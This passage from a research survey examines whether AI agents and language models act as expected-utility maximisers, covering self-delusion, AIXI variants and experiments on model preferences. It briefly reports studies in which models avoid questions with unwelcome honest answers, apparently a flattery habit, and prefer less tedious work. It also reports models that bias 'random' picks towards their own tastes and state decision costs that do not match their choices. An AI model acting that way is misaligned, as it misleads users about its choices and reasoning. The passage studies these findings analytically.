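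A language model's earlier words can mislead it in the same way as the pulls. In the training text, a person who wrote that cheeseburgers were on the menu had often seen the menu. If a model writes that sentence as a guess, it may continue as though the writer had seen the menu. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text settles the hidden facts and large when it leaves them ambiguous. More data and a more capable network don't remove the bias, and training a new model on text that an earlier one wrote can reinforce it.

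The distinction also affects the earlier calculation, in which three bad acts planted in the history raised a predictor's probability that the agent was bad from 1% to 91%. A system that treated those acts as its own interventions would stay at 1%, because it would learn from their effects but not from the acts themselves. However, a chooser that is unsure of its own habits should also learn from the acts it really did choose. Those acts are good evidence about what it will do next, just as the professor's unwritten reviews are, but they aren't a reason to do the same again.

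Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* as a remedy. The model predicts the expert's next action, samples its own action from that prediction and continues from there. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the log loss depends on the probability the model gave that action. A model trained to the optimum this way imitates the expert while treating its own past actions as interventions.

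This needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond at every step. Recorded text can't replace the expert, because once the model's act differs from the recorded one, the rest of the record no longer shows what would have happened. Ortega and colleagues leave the case where only recorded text is available as an open problem. Reward training might also help, since it scores the results of the model's own outputs, but their argument doesn't establish that it does.

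### AIXI and joint AIXI

To see whether a system with unlimited data and computing power would still have this problem, we can consider AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000 and that no computer can run exactly. Roughly speaking, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. As observations and rewards arrive, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them. It then chooses the acts with the highest expected total reward.

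AIXI predicts its *percepts* (observations and rewards) but not its acts. It treats acts as inputs from outside the world, much as a person playing a video game presses buttons without being part of the game. Its acts therefore can't be evidence about which environment it is in, so in the example with H1 and H2 it would get 0.5 for both acts. The drawback is that AIXI can't represent itself as a part of the world that runs on the same physics as everything else.

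Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct fix, which they call joint AIXI. It applies one universal distribution ξ to the whole sequence of acts and percepts. If h is the history so far, a the next act and e the next percept, the prediction is

ξ(e | h, a) = ξ(h, a, e) / ξ(h, a).

Joint AIXI then plans for the highest expected reward under these predictions. Hypotheses that gave an act a higher probability gain weight when the agent takes it, so Wyeth and Hutter describe the agent as following a kind of evidential decision theory. With only H1 and H2, it would predict a good result with probability 0.74 after act 1 and 0.26 after act 2. The formula requires every act to have a positive probability, to avoid dividing by zero. The universal distribution meets that condition, but a system that was certain it would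 never take some act couldn't use the formula to predict that act's results.

Joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where each act is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the act. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. Infinitely often, the probability it gives to the correct reward is below 1 by at least a fixed margin, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem. If it gives the copying rule a starting weight of 1/1000, the probability it gives to the correct sequence never falls below 1/1000, so its total log loss never exceeds about 6.9.

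The probabilities in the universal distribution add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. For example, it might assign 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.39 unassigned. Dividing by the total, a step called normalization, turns 0.6 into 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with normalization the predictions approach certainty in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. The copying rule therefore fails because of the missing probability rather than a lasting belief in the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments with chance, but that question is open.

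The failure also needs a worst-case sequence of acts that no program could produce. Joint AIXI picks its own acts, and Wyeth and Hutter caution that it may never pick such a sequence. The best policy in the copying environment is to take act 1 every time, and the universal distribution easily predicts that sequence. But nobody has shown that joint AIXI finds this policy, or that it behaves well in reasonable environments generally.

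### Three repairs

AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments in its hypothesis class, so if it is used to predict its own actions, the true explanation of them isn't among its hypotheses. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning then don't apply, because they require a *grain of truth*, meaning that the process generating the history has positive prior weight. The three main repairs are all attempts to meet this requirement.

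Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did so in 2015 with a *reflective oracle*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. They let both the agent and the programs in its hypotheses consult the oracle, which makes the agent as hard to compute as the worlds it reasons about. This approach assumes that such an oracle is available, but a later result shows that a program with unlimited time can approximate a suitable one ever more closely. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a better computability result than any for AIXI itself. They add that the theory still describes an agent with unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

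Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and uses its beliefs about its own policy to predict its later actions, whereas AIXI plans them all. It can therefore face the professor's problem if those beliefs are too pessimistic. The framework requires an optimal policy to be among those it considers, and Wyeth and Hutter report a proof that reflective oracles make this possible.

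Self-AIXI also treats agent and environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter show that under this assumption, predictions of percepts match AIXI's up to a constant factor. In the small example, independence makes both probabilities 0.5. The agent avoids self-delusion only by assuming that its actions reveal nothing about the world except through their effects, an assumption that is false for two copies of one program.

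Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, instead keep the link. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes, which contain the agent itself and possibly other agents. They prove that if the agents give the true universe positive weight, their predictions converge to the truth and their play converges to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent chooses the best action according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. They also use reflective oracles to construct agents that consider every computable universe and still meet the grain-of-truth condition.

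Meulemans and colleagues use a prior that favours short programs. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight, and the similarity doesn't have to be added by hand. Their agents reason in line with evidential decision theory and can justify cooperating with a copy. A causal decision theorist can accept the convergence theorem and still reject that choice. The result is also limited by being subjective, since an agent that never takes some act gets no direct evidence of what would follow from it.

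### From ideal agents to trained models

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents are a good theoretical model of current AI systems built on language models, which also predict acts and percepts together. The comparison works best for a model that acts by sampling from its own predictions, because its acts then come from the same distribution it uses to forecast them. Joint AIXI, by contrast, plans its acts separately from its predictions. The comparison weakens once developers have trained the policy on reward.

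Similar copies also exist in practice. If a thousand trading agents run the same model and read the same news, one agent's decision to sell is evidence that the others are selling. An agent that predicts the price as if its own order were independent of the others' orders will underestimate the fall.

The proofs apply much less well to trained networks. They concern agents that consider every computable world and have unlimited time, while a trained network has a fixed size and has learned from a particular collection of text. Nobody can check whether it gives positive weight to the truth about itself, so its accuracy about its own behaviour has to be measured. The argument of Ortega and colleagues needs none of these idealisations and applies to any predictor, even a perfect one, that acts without information the people in its data had. The effects it describes also appear early. In the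 run that stuck with arm 3, the model had pulled that arm in four of the first five rounds. A theorem about behaviour in the limit therefore gives little assurance about a model that has to place an order after a few lines of text.

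## Whether language models' choices follow expected utility

Proofs about ideal agents don't establish what a trained network will do when offered a gamble, so researchers have studied the choices language models make. An expected-utility chooser must have preferences that fit a utility function, value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, and take the best option every time, not just more often than the others.

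### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 chat models which of two outcomes they preferred. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they concentrated on pairs where the preference looked close and on outcomes that had rarely come up.

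They then fitted a random utility model, in which choices follow utilities plus noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. Preferences count as coherent to the extent that the fitted utilities predict comparisons the researchers left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

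Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The largest models had cycles in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. If each answer agrees with one underlying ranking 70% of the time, 21% of triples are cycles, and getting below 1% takes about 99% agreement. So the largest models don't seem to draw each answer from a crowd split 70/30, as in the running example. However, taking the majority of many samples would also remove most cycles.

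### Lotteries, steps and free answers

A ranking of guaranteed outcomes can't show how a model treats risk, so the researchers added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's comparisons and checked it against the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability.

This test is harder to pass than it may look, because the utility scale comes from how consistently the model prefers one outcome to another. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, choices between lotteries fix the scale, but here nothing guarantees that it will fit them. Suppose the fitted utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.7 for 50 dollars and 1 for 100 dollars. An expected-utility chooser would value an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at 0.5. A model that only worked out the average winnings would value it at 0.7, the same as 50 dollars in hand.

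The gap shrank as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The same trend held when models had to supply the probabilities themselves, with a correlation of about −0.68 between score and gap. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 came close to the average over the individual candidates. This shows that the models weren't just multiplying numbers in the prompt. However, a general description tends to sound about as good as the typical case it covers, so a model could give it a utility near the average without weighing probabilities.

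Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. One start might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%. If the endings are worth 1 and 0, the starts should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made promotion less likely. The models' values therefore follow the ordinary links between events. But people also write approvingly of both hard work and promotion, and a predictor trained on such text would rank the situations in much the same way.

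Finally, the researchers replaced the "A" or "B" format with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities carry over from one kind of question to another, but a maximiser with those utilities would always name that option.

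### Whose preferences are they?

All of these results are consistent with the view that the models are only predicting text about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues argue against this view that unrelated habits picked up from the training text wouldn't fit together into a single ranking. They also trained linear probes on the models' internal activity, and in larger models the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. So the models seem to represent how good an outcome is before they answer.

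Part of the same study weakens that reply. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and gave it the same forced choices. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those it produced as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The model was predicting what these people would prefer, and its predictions were orderly. Coherent answers are therefore evidence of one consistent point of view, but that point of view may belong to a character. Gilg and colleagues found that one internal direction tracks the preferences of several characters, which suggests that the preferences a probe detects may also be a character's.

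Two further results look more like prediction than independent choice. Larger models had utilities more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because developers pretrain them on overlapping text. Similar post-training could also explain it. Larger models also valued delayed money more as people do. When the researchers offered a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, a hyperbolic curve fitted larger models' answers better than an exponential one.

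Under hyperbolic discounting, a sum n months away is worth its amount divided by 1 + kn. With k = 0.1, 1,080 dollars in a month is worth 982 dollars today, so the chooser takes 1,000 dollars now. If both payments are delayed by a year, the larger is worth 470 dollars today and the smaller 455, so the chooser prefers to wait for the larger. Once the year has passed, the chooser prefers the smaller payment again. Discounting at a constant rate never causes such reversals. The reversals don't contradict expected utility theory at any one moment, but someone whose only aim was a coherent plan over time wouldn't discount hyperbolically.

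### Wording and order

A preference should stay the same when the question is reworded. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long software-engineering records. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. But the options included both a global catastrophe and a free kayak, and a list that varied will produce high correlations even if many close comparisons flip. These checks are therefore stronger evidence of a stable broad ranking than of stability in any particular choice.

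The order of the options had a larger effect. When GPT-4o had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it picked whichever option was listed first, as "A". It took the money in both orders when the sum was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when the sum was 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to name one option. Treating such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better.

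This explanation is plausible, but the habit could still cost the model money. Suppose the model also answers "A" when the sum is 3,500 dollars. Someone offers it the car for its 3,500 dollars and lists the car first, so it takes the car. The same person then offers 3,000 dollars for the car and lists the money first, so it takes the money. The model has lost 500 dollars in two swaps, though it would surely refuse to exchange 3,500 dollars for 3,000 directly. An indifferent person can avoid this loss by keeping what they have, but a model that chooses whatever comes first would make both swaps.

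### Utilities from token probabilities

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios and required a one-token answer. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. For the seven models with public weights, they recorded the logits (the model's internal scores) of "A" and "B" directly. For the other five, they mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers. They presented each pair in both orders to separate the effect of the portfolios from the effect of position.

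Every model gave the higher probability to a portfolio with both a higher return and less risk. Rankings across separate questions were almost always transitive. In the paper's table, the transitivity score is 0.857 out of 1 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 0.957 for the others, although the text gives 0.957 as the lowest score.

The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. If both options were the same portfolio, several models put nearly all their probability on one label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals also shifted the odds between those two. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

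That failure is weaker evidence against expected utility than it seems. Expected utility theory requires the better of two options to remain the better one when a bad third option is added. It doesn't require the odds of choosing one over the other to stay fixed, since an ideal chooser always picks the better one. Buchanan and Foster's stricter condition comes from the random utility model, and its failure mainly shows that the strength of a model's preference between two options depends on what else is offered.

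They also tested whether one formula could describe each model's attitude to risk:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in per cent, and β measures aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, but the values differed by a factor of nearly four. For example, take a risky portfolio with μ = 10 and σ = 30, and a safer one with μ = 5 and σ = 10. Their values are 10 − 1,000β and 5 − 125β, so a model should prefer the safer one only if its β is above about 0.0057. Small changes in the prompt can move a model across that line:

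| Model | β, original prompt | β, compact list | β, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma 4 prefers the risky portfolio under all three wordings of the question. Ministral 3 switches from the safer portfolio to the risky one when the researchers rephrase the question. Llama 3.1 8B prefers the safer portfolio under the first wording, prefers the risky one under the second, and is almost indifferent under the third. The risk attitude of a model like this depends partly on the prompt.

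A model's choices can fit a stable formula without the model being a maximiser. The log odds of choosing one portfolio over another are κ times the difference in V, and κ was 1.48 for Gemma 4 but 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. If one portfolio is better by 2 units, Gemma 4 picks it 95% of the time and Llama 52%. Even for the most lopsided pair in the study's range, an 18% return with a deviation of 10% against a 2% return with a deviation of 55%, the fitted formula has Llama sampling the better portfolio only about 82% of the time. Llama still passes the dominance test, because any probability above one half counts as a pass. Greedy decoding would make Llama choose the better portfolio every time, but that consistency would be no better evidence of a preference than it was for the 70/30 predictor.

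### Sharing money and looking for work

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-weight models, two of them only in part, in the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*. One set of tasks, unlike portfolio choices, involved another person. The model divided a sum of money between itself and that person, who had no say in the split. Most models divided the money about equally.

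An equal split can maximise utility if the chooser cares about fairness. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's standard economic formula, each dollar by which a person is ahead of the other reduces their utility by b. Someone who keeps k of 100 dollars, with k at least 50, has utility k − b(2k − 100). This rises with k when b is below one half, so keeping everything is best, and falls with k when b is above one half, so an even split is best. Cook and colleagues estimated a stronger aversion to inequality in the models than experiments typically find in people.

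The models' fairness depended on how the decision was described, however. When the researchers presented the same kind of decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Switching from first-person to third-person wording also changed the results systematically. A model could value an exchange and a gift differently without contradiction if they are different outcomes, but if every rewording counts as a new outcome, no pattern of choices could conflict with expected utility. A predictor would also respond to these changes, because people who write about sharing and people who write about currency say different things.

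The other task was a job search. A worker receives wage offers one at a time and either accepts the current one permanently or turns it down and waits. Suppose every offer is 50 or 100 with equal chance and waiting pays nothing. Turning down 50 is worthwhile only if income next period counts for more than two thirds as much as income now, so the decision reveals how patient the worker is. No level of patience explains accepting 50 but turning down 60 in the same circumstances.

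Cook and colleagues could infer a level of patience from the models' decisions, but these decisions fitted the theory less consistently than the one-off divisions did. They also seemed to depend more on chance and on cues in the context. This matters for long tasks, where a model has to weigh the future by the same standard at every step.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In all the experiments so far, the model's answer had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead required 20 models from ten providers to name the task they preferred and then perform it. Some choices were between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Half of these tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and half were creative, such as writing metaphors. The models also chose which of two questions to answer, across 900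 pairs, and which of two professional tasks to start, across 720 pairs. The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, but the models could not have known this in advance.

On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that most strongly favoured one position. With the same exclusion, the correlation on the professional tasks was −0.25 over 13 models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer the figures for all the models, because they count a cycle as incoherent whether or not position caused it. This view is stricter than that of Mazeika and colleagues, and the two swaps with the car are a reason to take it. Wang and colleagues also mention a 2026 study in which Yamin and others found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

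When a model must do the task it chooses, its choice better predicts how it will behave when given real work. It is less clear that this requirement gives the model a stake in the choice. Economists pay people according to their choices because people care about money, but it is disputed whether a language model cares about what it has to write next.

When tedious and creative tasks were matched for output length, models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues find this surprising because developers train assistants to do tedious work. But people also dislike tedious work and write about it, so a model that predicts text could easily have learned to avoid it. A human comparison group would help here, but the study doesn't have one.

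Models also strongly preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by letting models write whatever they liked and then finding questions that would prompt similar writing. The models may have a taste for reflection, or they may prefer questions whose answers they already find probable, as a pure predictor with log-probability as its "reward" would.

Models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and of the effects found, this one looks most like a result of reward training. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess ratings, which means models would choose an otherwise similar question about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on people's approval taught models to flatter users, and that models now avoid awkward questions instead of flattering. None of the choices involved a gamble, though, so the study tests whether models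 have a stable order of preference, not whether they weigh outcomes by probability.

### Reasoning before choosing

If a model knows how to find the best option, it might choose better when it reasons first. Cook and colleagues found that the models often recognised well-known economic games in their written reasoning and referred to the standard results. They warn that such a model may act "more like an economics student than a simulated agent". Most of the models still gave away about half the money when keeping all of it would have paid more. The models may value fairness, so this isn't necessarily a failure to act on what they knew.

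The order in which portfolios are listed is a cleaner test of whether choices follow expected utility, since nobody has a reason to value a portfolio for being listed first. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, all four became more sensitive to the differences between portfolios, but the effect of position also grew, and in one model it changed direction.

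For Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning, being listed first added 0.17 to the log odds of a portfolio, and each unit of value added 0.039. Under greedy decoding, the model would therefore choose the first portfolio even if the other was up to 4.5 units better by its own fitted utility. With reasoning, these effects rose to 2.63 and 0.18, and the model would choose the first portfolio even if the other was up to 14 units better. The risky and safer portfolios in the earlier example differ by less than 4 units under this model's original β. All four models have only about 8 or 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of their reasoning. But the result shows that a model can explain a decision at length and still choose for a reason unrelated to the explanation.

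### The same model before and after training

Comparing a model before and after post-training would help distinguish what it learned by predicting text from what it learned through reward. Mazeika and colleagues tested only chat models, and Wang and colleagues list their lack of access to pretrained models as a limitation. The coin-flip test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was such a comparison, and it suggests that post-training adds preferences, but it didn't measure whether those preferences fit expected utility.

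Two experiments gave a chat model further training without using any reward. In one, Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly in which six imaginary Americans, based on census records, voted on each question. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the share of votes for each option, using the average log loss from the opening section with vote shares in place of frequencies in text.

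The researchers in effect trained the model to forecast a vote. After training, its stated preferences agreed with the majority on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%. In answer to open questions, it still named the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. These answers are the study's main evidence that models act on their utilities, and most of the agreement between answers and utilities remained after the researchers had replaced the utilities with a forecast of how other people would vote.

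Buchanan and Foster trained the same model to match the odds that their risk formula gives for a chosen β. They also penalised it for favouring an option because of its label and for changing its odds when a bad third option appeared. On new portfolios, they recovered a β of 0.00456 with a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 with a target of 0.0001. Both versions treated identical portfolios almost symmetrically, unlike the original model. A developer can therefore give a model a precise attitude to risk, at least for choices like these. But the model learned it by copying odds that the researchers had calculated, so passing coherence tests doesn't show that a model calculates expected utility itself.

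## Whether what models say about their preferences matches what they do

To find out how much risk a trading agent will take, one can fit a formula to its choices, as in the portfolio experiments, or ask it. Asking is much easier, but it only helps if the agent's stated preference matches its revealed preference. Training on text doesn't particularly encourage this match, because the people who write about what they value are often not the people whose choices appear in the text, and a model can lower its log loss on both kinds of passage without connecting them.

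### Probabilities, diagnoses and costs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models' stated preferences match what they do in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They described patients to a model and asked how likely the patient was to have a condition, what the model's diagnosis was, and how heavily each kind of mistake should count. The questions came in separate conversations, so no answer could influence another. The cases covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants.

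Suppose a missed illness is R times as bad as a false alarm, and the model gives illness a probability of p. A diagnosis of illness has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only if the patient is well. A diagnosis of no illness has an expected cost of p × R. The first is lower when

p > 1/(1 + R).

A model that says a missed illness is 5 times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever its probability is above 1/6, or about 17%. If it only diagnoses illness above 40%, its choices imply that a missed illness is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as bad. The two ratios lead to different diagnoses for every patient whose probability of illness is between 17% and 40%.

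The models could also decline to diagnose, which adds a third penalty. If declining is half as bad as a false alarm and R is 5, the best policy is to diagnose illness when the probability of illness is above 50%, rule it out below 10%, and decline in between.

Yamin and colleagues fitted a random utility model, with costs in place of utilities, because real decisions don't switch neatly at one probability. They then used the language model's own probabilities to work out which decision had the lowest expected cost for each patient, and counted how often the language model had made that decision.

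| Model | Match with costs stated in general | Match with costs stated for each patient | Match with costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

All four models tended to say that a missed illness was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Both versions of GPT-5 also overstated how bad it was to decline. Asking about a particular patient rather than the condition in general slightly improved the answers from Llama and from GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but made DeepSeek's worse.

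The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions they were then tested on. Fitted costs can also match well when a model is only following a fixed habit. In some tasks models nearly always declined, and a near-zero cost of declining fits those decisions almost perfectly. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of the diabetes decisions and the stated costs matched none, which looks more like a habit than a careful weighing of costs that the model then misreported.

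In three of the four tasks, the costs Llama stated for each patient matched more of its decisions than the fitted costs did. For heart disease, the stated costs matched 68% of decisions and the fitted costs matched 49.5%. The fitted costs can match fewer decisions because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of all the decisions together, not the number of exact matches. Neither set of costs describes Llama's decisions well, so it doesn't seem to have a clear policy that it describes badly.

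Yamin and colleagues asked what the relative costs "should be", and the general version of the question was about designing a system to support doctors. A doctor could sincerely answer that missing a serious illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm and still be slower to diagnose than that ratio implies. The experiment measures the gap between a model's advice and its practice. That gap is a problem for anyone relying on the advice, but it doesn't show that the model would fail if asked to forecast its own diagnoses. A text predictor could produce the same gap by giving the ratio that medical writers recommend.

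In another condition, the researchers copied the model's own probability from the earlier conversation into the request for a diagnosis. The match between decisions and fitted costs rose to 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 94.5% for DeepSeek, 86.9% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85% for Llama. So a model can produce a forecast for a patient without fully using it to make a decision about that patient. But a model that applies any fixed cutoff to the number in the prompt will fit some ratio of costs, so even a perfect score doesn't show that it calculated expected costs.

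### When the user supplies the costs

A user who doesn't trust a model's stated costs could tell it which costs to use. Yamin and colleagues tried this and measured how far the fitted ratio moved towards the target on a logarithmic scale. If a model's choices imply a ratio of 1.5 and the target is 6, a new ratio of 3 is halfway there, because 3 is double 1.5 and 6 is double 3. They counted a model as roughly on target if it moved 80% to 120% of the way, which in this example means a new ratio between about 4.5 and 7.9.

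The models usually moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Of the four, GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to stop short of it. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move the wrong way. The models moved the wrong way more often for the ratio between missed illnesses and false alarms than for the penalty for declining.

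Revealed preferences still helped predict the effect of these instructions. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much a model's decisions should improve if it kept its probabilities and adopted the user's costs exactly. The calculated improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation was 0.91 when they instead used the costs the model appeared to have adopted, but this calculation uses decisions the model made after reading the instructions, so it isn't a true forecast.

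Giving the models better probabilities was meant to change only their beliefs, but it also changed their utilities, which expected utility theory treats as a separate input. If only the beliefs had changed, combining the new probabilities with a model's old utilities should have predicted its improvement, but the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. Allowing the utilities to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75. With a probability in the prompt, the models declined less often, as if declining now had a lower utility.

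Mistakes in the stated probabilities could have distorted the fitted costs. When the researchers added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the main cost ratios typically moved by no more than 2.5%. Small random errors therefore don't explain the mismatch.

### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

People who want something usually put in more effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same for outcomes they say they prefer. They had each of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving 1,000 people from a particular country. They fitted utilities to these answers in the same way as *Utility Engineering*. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the comparisons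 left out of the fit, so each model had a coherent ranking.

The researchers then told the models that they were entering a competition. If a model's essay won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome. In one version of the prompt this was an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Besides essays, the models wrote summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three language models compared the two versions without seeing the outcomes and picked the better one by majority vote. The researchers also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected quality:

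| First version | Second version | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Outcome the model ranked high | Ordinary prompt | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Urged to make every effort | Ordinary prompt | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Described as "world-class" | Described as "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
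| Harmful outcome | No outcome stated | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. Neither widening the gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays changed this.

The models didn't behave as an expected-utility chooser would. If trying harder doesn't reduce its utility, such a chooser should write its best essay for any outcome it values at all, so high- and low-ranked outcomes would produce equally good work. But the models weren't writing their best, because urging them produced better work. If effort does reduce utility, essay quality should depend on how much the chooser values the outcome. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and uses up 0.5 units of utility. The effort is worthwhile for an outcome worth 10 units, where it gains 1 unit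 on average, but not for an outcome worth 2, where it gains only 0.2. The models' rankings didn't affect the quality of their essays in this way.

The models may not have believed that the sponsor would fund anything. The last row of the table is partial evidence against this, because harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt made the writing worse, which suggests that the models took some notice of what the sponsor would fund. But developers train models not to help with harmful projects, so a model could write a poor essay for one without believing that anyone would fund it. The experiment rules out large effects in these competitions, but a more convincing prize might work.

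The results fit the view that a model predicts what a character would write. "World-class" describes the writer, and a request for maximum effort describes the writing, so both should change what a good predictor produces next. Knowing whether a sponsor will save pandas or people is little help in predicting how well the essay will read.

### Choosing tasks, giving advice and making estimates

Other experiments find a closer match between stated preferences and behaviour, but they measure different behaviour. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, each model chose one of two tasks and carried it out. The larger the gap between a model's ratings for the two tasks, the more likely it was to choose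 the one it rated higher. The researchers offered each pair twice. When a model chose the same task both times, its rating for that task was about 12 points higher on average than its rating for the other, but when it switched, the two ratings didn't differ significantly.

The link may not have been strong for every model. The researchers report regression coefficients above 0.016. If these give the change in log odds for each point of difference, then at a coefficient of 0.016, a 50-point gap would raise the chance of choosing a task from 50% to only about 69%.

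Nahum and colleagues also found that models did better on tasks they rated as more motivating, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 between ratings and judged performance. This may not contradict the results of the writing competitions, because Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the consequences of doing it well. The models gave low ratings to repetitive jobs such as counting from one to a billion, which they would also be unlikely to complete. A low rating might therefore be a correct forecast of poor performance rather than a sign of low motivation that caused it.

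Changing the prompt while keeping the task fixed gave weaker results. Models were more likely to choose a task when promised a $1,000 reward for it, but encouraging prompts didn't consistently improve their work. Discouraging prompts made it worse. Like the harmful outcomes in the competitions, these results show that describing a situation to a model more easily worsens its performance than improves it.

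*When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (Slama and others, 2026) falls between these positions. According to Zhou and Ackerman, models' preferences in that study predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. To give advice or refuse a request, a model only has to choose between things it can easily write, whereas performing better also requires skill.

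In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) give more examples of behaviour that takes no extra skill. They asked models how much they liked various human leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred, even when they had access to a clock they could have used to choose randomly.

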